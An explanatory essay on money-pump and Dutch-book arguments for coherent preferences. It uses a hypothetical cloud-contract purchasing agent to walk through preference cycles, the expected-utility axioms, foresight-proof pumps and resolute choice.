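# Money pumps and Dutch books as a test for incoherent preferences in AI agents

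## Pairwise choices, consistency axioms and the trader

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when it makes it, that leaves the agent with less than it could have kept by not trading. A Dutch book is the betting equivalent, a set of bets that are each fair according to the agent's own probabilities but together lose the agent money whatever happens. Philosophers and economists use both as tests of consistency. The argument is that if a trader with no inside knowledge is certain to take an agent's money, the agent's own preferences or probabilities are at fault.

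Money pump and Dutch book arguments were first made about people, but they apply equally well to software that chooses between options on somebody's behalf. Some writers on AI have taken them as a reason to expect that very capable AI agents will end up with consistent preferences. Judging that claim requires being precise about what "consistent" means and what the trader may know.

### Preference, indifference and no ranking

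The starting point is a preference relation, which records for each pair of options whether the agent likes one at least as much as the other. Write X ≿ Y for "the agent likes X at least as much as Y". Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book that defends the whole family of arguments, defines three further relations from this one:

- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
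- Indifference, X ∼ Y: both X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X hold.
- No ranking, X ∥ Y: neither holds. Gustafsson's term for this is a preferential gap.

Indifference and a gap look the same to an observer, since the agent has no favourite in either case. A small change in one option can distinguish them. If an orange gets slightly worse, someone who was indifferent between it and an apple will take the apple, while someone who couldn't compare the two may still have no ranking.

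A preference is also different from a choice. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, suggested treating preference as a disposition that lasts over a period, with particular choices as evidence for it. They reasoned that choices happen one after another, so a person who picks A over B, then B over C, then C over A may have changed their mind between picks, and each pick may have come from a ranking that was consistent at the time.

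An agent's comparison layer is the part that takes two options and returns the one the agent would choose, or returns no ranking. It needn't store a list of rankings. Gustafsson compares having preferences to owning a calculator, which works out each sum on request rather than storing every possible answer.

Current AI systems compare options in several ways. In the simplest, a language model reads descriptions of two options and is asked "A or B?" Its answer can vary between runs or with the order of the options, so inferring a preference requires a rule set in advance, such as counting A as preferred only if the model chooses it in nearly all runs and in both orders. An answer of "it depends" might indicate a gap in the model's preferences or a habit of phrasing.

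Another form is a model that judges pairs of outputs, such as two drafts of the same email, and returns the better one. Developers use such judges to grade and train other models. If the judge gives each draft a fixed score separately and then compares the scores, its choices can't form a cycle, because the scores put the drafts in order. The design doesn't rule out cycles if the judge instead reads both drafts together and picks a winner.

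The comparison layer can also be a simple vote among several criteria, which can produce incoherent preferences even without randomness or error in the system.

### Three cloud contracts

For example, a purchasing agent might have to choose one of three cloud-computing contracts, A, B and C, for a company. From best to worst, the contracts rank A, B, C on price; B, C, A on speed; and C, A, B on reliability. The agent compares two contracts at a time and prefers the one that ranks higher on at least two criteria.

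| Comparison | Price | Speed | Reliability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A ≻ B |
| B or C | B | B | C | B ≻ C |
| C or A | A | C | C | C ≻ A |

The agent's pairwise choices therefore form a preference cycle. It makes each choice without hesitation and for a respectable reason, because the contract it picks is better on two of the three criteria. But whichever contract it ends up with, it prefers another. Davidson and colleagues considered this the basic defect of such preferences. They held that a rational agent chooses an option to which it prefers no other, and a cycle contains no such option. A trader can also charge the agent fees for swapping contracts until it holds the one it started with.

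As Gustafsson notes, the Marquis de Condorcet described this structure for majority voting in 1785, with voters in place of criteria. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May gave a version in which a single person judges options on three criteria.

The cycle comes from how the comparison layer combines the rankings on price, speed and reliability. Other rules applied to the same rankings produce no cycle. If the agent added up each contract's places in the three rankings, it would be indifferent among the contracts, because each comes first once, second once and third once, for a score of six. If it preferred one contract to another only when all three criteria agreed, it would leave every pair unranked, because the three never agree.

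A circle of choices counts as a cycle only if each label stands for the same thing every time it appears. Gustafsson discusses a person who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. Staying at home isn't cowardly when the alternative is Rome, so "home" covers two different options and the choices don't form a cycle. Contract A, however, is the same option whether the alternative is B or C, at least if the company cares only about price, speed and reliability.

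### The four axioms and what they prove

The standard definition of consistency comes from the axioms of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The axioms apply to lotteries, which are options with known probabilities of various outcomes. A contract that is certain to perform as described counts as a lottery with one outcome. The notation pX + (1 − p)Z means a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

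| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which the agent prefers. | For 0 < p < 1: X ≿ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≿ pY + (1 − p)Z |
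| Continuity | If Y lies between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some mixture is worse. | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are p and q between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z |

Completeness requires the agent to prefer one option or be indifferent in every pairwise comparison. The majority rule satisfies this for the three contracts because an odd number of criteria with no ties always produces a winner in each pair. The rule that waits for unanimity does not satisfy it.

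The majority rule violates transitivity. Given A ≻ B and B ≻ C, the axiom requires A ≿ C, but the agent has C ≻ A. Transitivity also rules out some preferences that contain no strict cycle. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and likes three better. If taste is all that matters to this person, they are indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefer three to one, which violates transitivity.

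Independence concerns risk. An agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, because the two flips differ only in what happens on heads. The table gives the simplest of several versions of the axiom, which vary in strength. Gustafsson's list of basic axioms uses a weaker version that covers only strict preference. It still suffices for the theorem when the other three axioms hold.

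Continuity excludes infinitely large differences in value. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept even the smallest chance of death for a chance at the second bar. For that person, no lottery between two bars and death is better than one bar for certain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility. That is, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, such that for any two lotteries X and Y, where outcome o has probability p(o) under X and q(o) under Y:

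X ≿ Y if and only if Σ p(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ q(o)·u(o)

The sum on each side is over all the outcomes. An expected utility maximiser is any agent whose choices an observer can describe this way, as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted value. Conversely, every such agent satisfies the axioms.

The proof builds u from the agent's choices. Suppose a second purchasing agent does satisfy the axioms and ranks the contracts A ≻ B ≻ C. We set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Continuity, together with the other axioms, guarantees that there is a lottery between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B for certain. If that lottery gives a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, we set u(B) = 0.7.

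That number also determines the agent's preferences between options it has never been asked to compare. For example, in a coin flip between B and C, independence means the agent can replace B with the lottery it finds equally good, which turns the coin flip into a 35% chance of A and a 65% chance of C. So the agent must prefer a 40% chance of A, with C otherwise (u = 0.40), to the coin flip (u = 0.35).

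No such function exists for the first agent, because it would need u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), which no three numbers can satisfy.

The theorem does not require the agent to compute u or to contain anything that resembles it. The scale of u is partly arbitrary, since adding a constant to u or multiplying it by a positive number leaves every choice the same. The axioms do not limit what the agent wants, so an agent that sought out the slowest and most expensive contract available could satisfy all four.

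Preferences that satisfy a set of axioms like this are usually called "coherent", though writers differ about which set. For the theorem, coherent preferences must satisfy all four axioms. An agent's probabilities are called coherent when they obey the laws of probability.

### What the trader may know

The axioms may look reasonable, but a critic can ask why anyone should obey them. One answer is that an agent that violates an axiom is exploitable, meaning that a trader can use at least one money pump or Dutch book against it.

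The loss counts against the agent only if the trader, apart from knowing the agent's choices, has no information that the agent lacks. A trader who has heard that the company behind contract B will fail next week can profit from any agent, coherent or not, and the profit shows only that the agent was uninformed. Gustafsson also requires that the agent know the whole series of offers before the first one arrives. In his view, preferences that would force an agent to pay for what it could keep for free in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. He therefore doesn't need to assume that such a trader is likely to turn up.

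An agent that a trader has pumped has followed a dominated strategy, which is a plan that does worse than another available plan in at least one case and better in none. The agent would have done better by refusing every offer. An agent can also follow a dominated strategy without losing money to a trader, for example by ignoring a free upgrade. Gustafsson counts only the loss to a trader as a sign of irrationality, because in some infinite series of offers even an expected utility maximiser has to pass up a sure gain.

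A money pump exploits incoherent preferences, while a Dutch book exploits incoherent probabilities, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The cloud-contract example is a money pump and involves no probabilities. For a Dutch book, suppose an agent puts a 60% chance on a server outage tomorrow and also a 60% chance on no outage. It then considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if there is an outage, and also for a ticket that pays a dollar if there isn't. If it buys both for $1.20, it collects exactly one dollar and loses 20 cents whether or not the outage happens.

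Gustafsson treats Dutch-book arguments as money-pump arguments for one requirement, that an agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. That seems a sensible way to relate the two, but a Dutch book doesn't support the four axioms above, because an agent can have cyclic preferences even if its degrees of belief obey those laws, and acyclic preferences even if they don't.

### Where the arguments come from

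The betting argument came first, in a 1926 paper by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, that was published in 1931, after his death. *The Next Swan*, an essay on Ramsey's account of belief, quotes his remark that a person with incoherent degrees of belief could have "a book made against him by a cunning better". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea independently and was publishing on it by 1930. The classic statement is de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937), which contains his theorem that only probabilities obeying the standard laws are safe from such a book. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, traces that text to lectures de Finetti gave in Paris in 1935.

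Davidson and colleagues published the argument against cyclic preferences in 1955, crediting the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In their example, a Mr. S. has three job offers: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the difference in salary is small, so he ranks full above associate and associate above assistant. But he prefers assistant to full, because that difference in salary is large enough to outweigh rank. His department head notices and starts charging him for each switch.

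They may not have meant the story as a money pump in the modern sense. On the reading Gustafsson favours, their point was that Mr. S. would regret any choice from the three, and the payments only illustrate this. The term "money pump" dates from 1965, in work by the psychologist Ward Edwards and two colleagues. Gustafsson's own case is much more ambitious. He claims to have compelling money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but concedes that for continuity he has only an argument that comes close to one.

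## How a trader takes money from an agent with a preference cycle

The purchasing agent that compares cloud contracts by a majority of criteria prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose it holds contract A and has $100 to spend on fees. A trader who holds B and C announces three swaps in advance, each for a $1 fee: the agent can trade A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The agent pays for its final contract later, so the ledger tracks only the fees.

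| Stage | Agent holds | Why it accepted | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | | $100 |
| After trade 1 | C | C beats A on speed and reliability | $99 |
| After trade 2 | B | B beats C on price and speed | $98 |
| After trade 3 | A | A beats B on price and reliability | $97 |

The agent is back to the contract it began with and has $3 less. The trader again holds B and C and can repeat the offers. After 33 rounds the agent has $1 left.

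The trader can take the agent's money without hiding anything or meaning any harm. In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), the philosopher Tom Dougherty describes an ice-cream seller who tells his customer the whole series of trades beforehand and lets her name the fee, so long as she pays something. He could sincerely want people to have the flavour they like best. If she acts on her cyclic preferences each time, she still ends up with her original pint and less money.

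The trader can also make money by charging only one fee. In Gustafsson's standard version, the first two swaps are free and the agent pays only to get A back. Gustafsson thinks the size of the loss makes no difference, though some critics object that it might be negligible.

### What the trades depend on

The simple pump has five premises:

- The agent decides on each swap in isolation, as if no other offer would follow.
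- It will pay some small amount for an option it prefers.
- The fee is too small to change its ranking.
- The trader can offer every option in the cycle.
- Contract A is the same option when it comes back.

Deciding in isolation is the least realistic of these. Gustafsson himself finds the simple pump unconvincing for this reason, since an agent that knows all three offers in advance can see that accepting them all would lose it money. A forum post, *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, makes the same objection, that someone with cyclic preferences over pizza toppings could refuse to trade after realising what the trader was doing. Traders can use other series of offers against agents that look ahead. Some software does decide in isolation, for example an agent that calls its comparison layer separately for each offer and keeps no record of earlier ones.

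The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *a confusion about preference orderings* that the pump works entirely because the agent is assumed to look only one step ahead. In this view, such short-sightedness is bad for any agent, including one whose preferences contain no cycle. Suppose an agent prefers C to A and A to B, holds A, and can reach C only by going through B. If it looks just one step ahead, it will stay at A forever.

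The simple pump needs an agent that is short-sighted and has cyclic preferences. A short-sighted agent with acyclic preferences can miss out on gains, but no trader can charge it a fee for a series of trades that ends where it began. The agent accepts a trade only if it prefers the result, fee included. If it started with A and ended with A minus the fee, each trade would have taken it to something it preferred. But it also prefers A to A minus the fee, so its preferences would form a cycle, which contradicts the assumption that they are acyclic.

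The premise that the agent will give up something to trade rests on the idea that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another must prefer it by some margin. The trader can take anything the agent would rather have more of, so it could make the purchasing agent accept an extra day's delay instead of taking a dollar. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in an agent giving money away if it doesn't care about money at all.

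A trader also has to be able to make the offers. A cloud provider that forbids customers to transfer contracts would block the pump, even though the agent's preferences would still be cyclic. Gustafsson's argument needs only a possible trader, so practical obstacles like this one don't trouble him. He is more concerned about preferences between options that nobody could offer together. For the person who thinks it cowardly to turn down the mountains, one such option is "home when the only alternative is Rome". No trader can offer a choice between that and the mountains, because Rome would then no longer be the only alternative. Gustafsson's solution is to describe the option by what the person may reasonably care about, which is staying at home without being a coward. He thinks a choice between that and mountaineering is possible, so if the person still prefers the mountains, a trader could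 exploit the cycle.

### How small the fee has to be

A⁻ denotes contract A with the fee deducted. The last trade requires A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B, so the agent would rather not pay the fee, but would rather pay it and get A than keep B.

Whether $1 is small enough depends on the prices. Suppose A costs $1,000, B $1,050 and C $1,100, and the agent counts the fee as part of the price. Swapping from B to A then means paying $1,001 instead of $1,050, so A is still better on price and reliability. Any fee under $50 would work for this swap and for the swap from C to B. With a fee of $60, A would cost $1,060 and the agent would keep B, which would then be better on both price and speed. An agent that only counts criteria would swap from A to C at any fee, because C is already worse on price and better on the other two criteria.

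Some agents may refuse even the smallest possible fee. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump*, a short forum post, describes an agent that prefers A to B so slightly that it wouldn't give up any coin, however small, to get A. The trader could instead charge by lottery, so that the agent pays the coin only if some unlikely event occurs. Gustafsson suggests this for agents that care only about things that come in whole units. The trader is then no longer certain to profit but still risks nothing.

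According to the post, someone has to generate the probability with coins or another physical device, and some probabilities are too small for any device to produce. One commenter thought a cheap lottery ticket, with odds of perhaps one in a billion, would be good enough for practical purposes. The response was that only the agent can decide what is good enough, because the preferences are its own.

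The objection is sound but applies to very few agents. If the agent would pay anything for one of the swaps, the trader can charge for that one and give the others away. Dougherty's seller doesn't have to guess the amount, because the customer chooses it. An agent is safe only if every preference in its cycle is too weak for it to accept even the smallest chance anyone could arrange of paying the smallest fee. That agent would lose nothing however often the trader took it round the cycle. The post concedes that such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent among the three options.

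The objection matters more for Gustafsson's claim that every cyclic preference is irrational. To cover cycles of very weak preferences, he has to assume that a rational agent who strictly prefers one option to another would still prefer it after paying some small amount for it. The money pump can't establish that assumption.

### Cycles that contain indifference

Some intransitive preferences, such as the coffee drinker's, don't form a strict cycle. Suppose another agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between C and A. The simple pump fails at the first trade, because this agent has no reason to pay for C. The trader can solve this by adding a small bonus to C. If the agent values C and A equally, it should prefer C plus one cent to A.

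| Stage | Agent holds | Payment | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | | $100.00 |
| After trade 1 | C | Trader pays 1 cent | $100.01 |
| After trade 2 | B | Agent pays $1 | $99.01 |
| After trade 3 | A | Agent pays $1 | $98.01 |

The agent has lost $1.99. Paying a small bonus for swaps between tied options also works when the cycle contains two ties, as with A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A. The trader pays a cent on each of the first two swaps and charges $1 for the third, for a profit of 98 cents. The trader profits as long as the bonuses add up to less than the agent will pay for the swaps it strictly prefers.

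Gustafsson gets the same result by making A slightly worse instead of C slightly better. For the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A, the steps are:

1. Because A ≻ B, there is some A⁻ such that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B.
2. Because C ∼ A and A⁻ is a slightly worse version of A, C ≻ A⁻.
3. Therefore B ≻ C ≻ A⁻ ≻ B, which is a strict cycle.

The second step is open to dispute. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost $1, even though they prefer the free Boston trip to the one that costs $1. A small fee doesn't break the tie for this person. Gustafsson admits that he can't rule this case out, because the assumption that small fees break ties is a special case of transitivity, which he is trying to defend. He answers that an indifference this insensitive to money behaves like a preferential gap, so he uses the same kind of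 pump against both.

He also has a method that needs no bonuses. Take three events, exactly one of which will happen, and three gambles on them:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 2 | B | C | A |
| Gamble 3 | C | A | B |

The method relies on a dominance principle, under which one gamble is better than another if its outcome is at least as good in every event and better in some event that has a chance of happening. With A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A, gamble 1 gives a better outcome than gamble 2 in events 1 and 2 and an equally good one in event 3, so the agent should prefer gamble 1. By the same reasoning, it should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. These preferences form a strict cycle, so the trader can run the pump on the gambles instead of the contracts.

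The economist Philippe Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, found two limits to an earlier version of this method. One is that the agent assigns its own probabilities to the events. When the original preferences contain two ties, each gamble beats the next in only one event. If the agent is certain that one of those events won't happen, it loses one of the preferences that form the cycle, even if the trader insists that the roulette wheel is fair.

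The other limit is that an agent's preferences may depend on which event happens. Mongin's example is a rock climber who is choosing between three mountains for next year and doesn't know what shape he will be in. He will find the climbs equally dull if he is in excellent shape and equally horrendous if he is in mediocre shape. He will prefer the highest mountain to the lowest only if he is in fair shape, and even then he will be indifferent between the middle one and either of the others. With these three conditions as the events, he has a strict preference between only one pair of gambles, so there is no cycle.

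Mongin rejects the idea of letting a coloured wheel determine the outcomes, even if the climber doesn't care about colours, because the climber is still uncertain about his condition. There are now nine combinations of colour and condition, and the colour alone doesn't determine which preferences apply.

However, we can apply the dominance principle to all nine combinations. In the six where the climber is in excellent or mediocre shape, every pair of gambles ties. In the three where he is in fair shape, each gamble beats the next under one colour and ties with it under the others. The strict cycle therefore returns, as long as he thinks he might be in fair shape whichever colour comes up. The argument still doesn't cover agents that care about the device itself, such as someone superstitious about colours, or agents that assign some of the events zero probability.

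### Whether coming back to A is a loss

The pump harms the agent only if A with $97 is worse for it than A with $100. nostalgebraist argues that discussions of preference cycles often blur this point. Suppose A, B and C are complete states, containing everything the agent cares about. An agent that goes round the loop 10,000 times and returns to A is then back where it started in every way it cares about, so it hasn't been harmed. If the agent also cares about money, the states have to include money. A with $10 and A with $7 are then different states, and the trades never return the agent to its starting point, because each loop leaves it with less money.

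This describes the pump accurately, but it is a weak objection to it. Gustafsson's version ends at A⁻, which the agent ranks below A. The agent's preferences among the contracts are cyclic when the amount of money is held fixed, and it loses money because a trader charges it for following them. The argument does fail for an agent that doesn't care about the fee, since the fee takes nothing that agent values.

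An agent that cares about the course of events as well as where it ends up is a harder case. nostalgebraist leaves such preferences out because the path would have to be written into the states. A commenter on the post points out that an agent that happily pays to go from A to B to C and back may like that history of the world. Its preferences over whole histories could be acyclic. Someone who pays $3 for a ride on a Ferris wheel also ends up where they started with less money, but nobody has exploited them. Someone replying under *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* similarly says that if you like going in cycles, you prefer the movement and not any of the states.

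If every difference in history can make a new option, though, no series of choices could count as inconsistent. An agent could defend any payment by saying that "A⁻ when it could have kept A" is a different option from A⁻. An observer could likewise describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function over histories. Gustafsson therefore proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This blocks the agent's defence, but it requires a judgement about what an agent may reasonably care about, which the four axioms alone don't provide.

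A particular agent's own choice may show whether the $3 it pays for three swaps is a loss. At the start, a tester can offer it A for $1,000 with no swaps or A for $1,003 after three swaps. If the purchasing agent ignores any criterion on which the options tie, it will choose the first, which is cheaper and equal on speed and reliability. The swaps are then worth nothing to it, and the $3 is a loss by its own ranking. An agent that chose the second would be paying for something it wanted.

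## Agents that look ahead or keep to a plan

The usual objection to the simple pump is that an agent with foresight would refuse to trade. The philosopher Frederic Schick raised it in 1986, writing that someone who sees what is coming need not act "as if he wore blinders", and it became the common view. In his 2000 paper *Money Pump with Foresight*, Wlodek Rabinowicz admits that he had argued the same way five years earlier, then describes a pump that works on agents who look ahead.

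### Working back from the last offer

Philosophers usually model foresight as backward induction. The agent starts with the last choice it could face, where only its preference between two outcomes matters. It treats that choice as settled, decides the one before it, and works back to the present.

Suppose the purchasing agent, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, holds contract A and $100. The trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, at $1 a swap, and leaves for good if the agent refuses. The agent reasons as follows:

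1. At the last offer it would hold B with $98. It prefers A with $97, so it would accept.
2. At the middle offer, accepting therefore leads to A with $97, while refusing leaves it with C and $99. It prefers C, so it would refuse.
3. At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to C with $99, while refusing leaves it with A and $100. It prefers C even after the fee, so it accepts.

The agent makes one swap and stops. The trader earns $1, but the agent has paid for a contract it prefers to its old one, so this isn't exploitation.

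For this to work, the agent has to predict its own choices as well as the trader's offers. Gustafsson describes a "naive" chooser that surveys every plan, picks one with an acceptable outcome and takes the first step without checking whether it will carry out the rest. It would never pick the plan that ends with paying for A, because another plan gives it A for free. But it might pick the plan that stops at B. Once it holds B, it can no longer get A for free and pays to swap B for A, so the trader has pumped it even though it looked at every outcome in advance.

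### A trader who comes back

Backward induction protects the agent from the simple pump because a refusal ends the trading. In Rabinowicz's version there are three rounds whatever the agent does. In each round the trader offers the next contract in the cycle for $1, and if the agent refuses, he repeats the offer in the next round. The outcome depends only on how many swaps the agent makes:

| Swaps made | Contract held | Money left |
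|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | $100 |
| 1 | C | $99 |
| 2 | B | $98 |
| 3 | A | $97 |

The agent prefers each of these outcomes to the one above it. In the last round it will swap whatever it holds. In the second round it knows it will swap once more, so swapping now moves its final outcome down one row, to something it prefers. In the first round it knows it will swap in both later rounds, so it is choosing between B with $98 and A with $97. It prefers A with $97, so it accepts, makes all three swaps, and ends with its original contract and $3 less. Rabinowicz proved the same result for cycles of any length and any number of trips around them, provided the fees never change the agent's ranking of the contracts.

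Critics of backward induction object that it requires the agent to keep trusting itself to be rational after it has made a mistake. Suppose that, after accepting the first swap, the agent would irrationally refuse everything else and stay with C. If it refused the first swap, it would make the two later ones and end with B, which it prefers to C. Refusing would then be rational, and the agent would behave irrationally only if it had already made the irrational choice to accept. An agent could consistently expect this of itself and avoid the loss. To rule this out, we have to assume that the agent would stay rational, and trust itself to, even after acting irrationally, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

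### Paying before the trading starts

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump that doesn't need this assumption. Gustafsson's book calls it the upfront pump. The agent starts with A, and the trading ends as soon as it accepts an offer:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It pays $1 and keeps A | It gets offer 2 |
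| 2 | It swaps A for B | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | It swaps A for C | It keeps A for free |

The agent could keep A for free by declining all three offers. But it prefers C to A, so it would take C at offer 3. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. That makes offer 1 a choice between B and A with $1 less, so the agent pays the dollar.

Every choice that backward induction recommends in this pump ends the trading. We therefore only have to assume that the agent is rational, and expects to be, at any offer it reaches without a mistake. Suppose it could reach offer 3 without a mistake. At offer 2, it would know that it would take C at offer 3. But it prefers B to C, so declining B was a mistake. Now suppose it could reach offer 2 without a mistake. At offer 1, it would know that it would take B at offer 2. But it would rather pay $1 and keep A than end up with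 B, so declining offer 1 was also a mistake, and the only rational choice is to pay.

A short-sighted agent does better here. It declines to pay for a contract it already has, declines B because it prefers A, and then takes C for free. A trader who uses the upfront pump therefore has to know that the agent looks ahead, but the persistent trader doesn't, because both kinds of agent make all three swaps.

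Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also show that the loss can grow. If the agent always prefers the next option in the cycle when it costs only a cent more, the trader can lengthen the series, raising the price by a cent at each step, until the agent pays over a million dollars at the first offer.

The purchasing agent can lose its whole $100 in three offers. It only counts criteria, so it ranks C above A at any fee, and the trader can attach a $100 fee to each offer. The agent prefers C with the fee to A without it, B with the fee to C with the fee, and A with the fee to B with the fee. When it looks ahead, it pays $100 to keep the contract it already holds.

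The upfront pump reverses an older puzzle from Rabinowicz, in which a trader pays the agent small rewards for swaps that lead back to its original contract. An agent with a preference cycle that uses backward induction refuses the first swap and misses the free money. The upfront pump makes such an agent pay even though none of the recommended choices leads to further offers, which Rabinowicz still believed was impossible in 2014.

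Dougherty's pump avoids backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. The trader offers to swap a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and a unit of B for one of A at a fee. The agent prefers to accept each swap whatever it does about the others, but accepting all three leaves it with what it started with, minus the fee. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that the pump works only for goods that come in interchangeable units, and only if the agent's preference for an extra unit doesn't depend on how many it has. The agent's earlier choices must also not affect its later ones.

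The foresight objection still appears in print. In *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, Gustafsson (2024) cites works from 2020 and 2022 as signs that the upfront pump is not yet widely known.

### Keeping to a plan

In the upfront pump, the agent pays at offer 1 because it knows it would take C at offer 3. If it could rely on itself to refuse C, it could decline every offer and keep A without paying. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this policy, which he called "resolute choice", in a 1990 book. A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it, even where it would have chosen differently without the plan.

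Such an agent needs a plan worth adopting, but in a preference cycle it prefers some other contract to each one. Rabinowicz replies that a preference between two options applies only to a choice between those two, and that the agent may judge differently when it considers the whole set. He calls a cycle benign if at least one option is worth choosing from the whole set, and vicious if none is. The three cloud contracts plausibly form a benign cycle, since their places in the three rankings balance out, so the agent can pick any of them and keep to it. It won't plan to pay for A, because it can have A for free. If the cycle is vicious, the agent has no plan worth adopting.

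The philosopher Isaac Levi, like Davidson and colleagues, thought that cyclic preferences leave no option a rational agent could choose, and so are irrational whether or not a trader could exploit them. Rabinowicz thinks this view overlooks benign cycles.

Whether resolute choice is rational depends on whether it is rational to refuse C at offer 3. The agent holds A, prefers C, can have C for free, and will get no further offers. Gustafsson argues that refusing is irrational because the agent would be choosing against its own all-things-considered preference. The agent adopted the plan to avoid paying a fee, and by offer 3 there is no fee left to avoid.

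McClennen held that a good plan must be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent carries it out. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a book chapter on his theory, the defence is that planning saves resources the agent values at both times. In the upfront pump, the agent at offer 3 still has its dollar only because it could rely on itself to refuse C. But keeping to the plan at that point gains it nothing more and means giving up a contract it prefers. Gustafsson's objection succeeds if each choice needs its own justification, but not if the benefits of a policy can justify each act under it. It is hard to see how the pump itself could settle which view is right. Rabinowicz takes an intermediate position. He thinks a resolute agent can't be exploited but that rationality doesn't require anyone to be resolute.

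A resolute agent may no longer have cyclic preferences. On one reading of resolute choice, the agent comes to prefer A to C when it adopts the plan, which stops the pump but also removes the cycle. Gustafsson counts this in favor of the money-pump argument, since an agent that has to give up its preferences to keep its money has conceded that something was wrong with them. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* similarly equates acting resolutely with keeping one's preferences transitive.

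On another reading, the cycle remains but the plan overrides it. The purchasing agent picks C when asked to compare A and C without a plan, but keeps A when offered C while following the plan. For Gustafsson, a preference is a disposition to rank options when comparing them, so the agent's preferences would still be cyclic. Someone who defined preference by what the agent chooses in each situation would find no cycle while the plan was in force. Testing each comparison separately could therefore reveal a cycle that no trader could exploit.

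The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a rule that doesn't require a fixed plan. The agent avoids, where it can, any step that could lead through permissible choices to an outcome it wouldn't pick from the full set. An agent following this rule refuses to pay for A in the upfront pump, because the full set includes A for free. Gustafsson answers that the argument by contradiction shows this refusal is irrational. Ahmed replies that the agent keeps its money whether or not the refusal is rational. Gustafsson considers that irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational, but it would matter a good deal to a company that uses such an agent. Gustafsson also describes a more elaborate pump that he thinks works on agents who follow Ahmed's rule.

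### Whether past trades matter

Schick also suggested that an agent may take past trades into account. An agent that would normally pay $1 to swap B for A might refuse if it had recently given A up for free. An agent needn't value a package of deals at the sum of its parts. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, compares this to cutlery, where a knife and a fork together are more useful than two knives.

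Gustafsson replies that the chance to keep A for free is a sunk cost. At the last offer of the simple pump, the agent can't get that chance back by keeping B. If it prefers A minus the fee to B, he sees no reason for it to care about what it could have had earlier.

In the upfront pump, the agent pays before it has traded anything, so it has no past trades to consider. It could still refuse because it dislikes being pumped. But once it has declined to pay, that danger has passed, and its usual preferences would lead it to take B. It can foresee this, so it knows from the start that it won't end up with A for free. Gustafsson concludes that it should already treat that outcome as unavailable.

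The sunk-cost reply concerns whether the refusal is rational. An agent that never bought back a contract it had given up would still be safe from the simple pump, but it would miss bargains, for example if the price of A had halved since.

### Deciding one offer at a time

Rabinowicz argues that these pumps all depend on the agent deciding on each offer as it arrives. Against the persistent trader, there are eight possible sequences of accepting and refusing. An agent that chose once among all eight would not accept every swap, even if its preferences were cyclic, because refusing every swap leaves it with the same contract and $3 more.

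He therefore concludes that if an agent is going to decide piecemeal, it should avoid cyclic preferences, because they leave it open to exploitation. Deciding everything at once would also protect it, but this is often difficult or impossible, especially when the offers are spread over time. On this view, the pumps don't show that cyclic preferences are irrational in themselves.

Levi thought even this overstated what the pumps show. At the first offer, the agent can't choose to refuse all three swaps, because it can only predict its later choices. It therefore never picks an option worse than another it has at that moment. In Levi's view, the agent's loss is a tax on its preferences, and rationality doesn't require anyone to avoid a tax. Rabinowicz replied that we can imagine an agent that could settle the whole series in advance but doesn't. Levi answered that ignoring available options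 is itself irrational. Rabinowicz thought this standard was too demanding, since every choice has more detailed versions that nobody considers.

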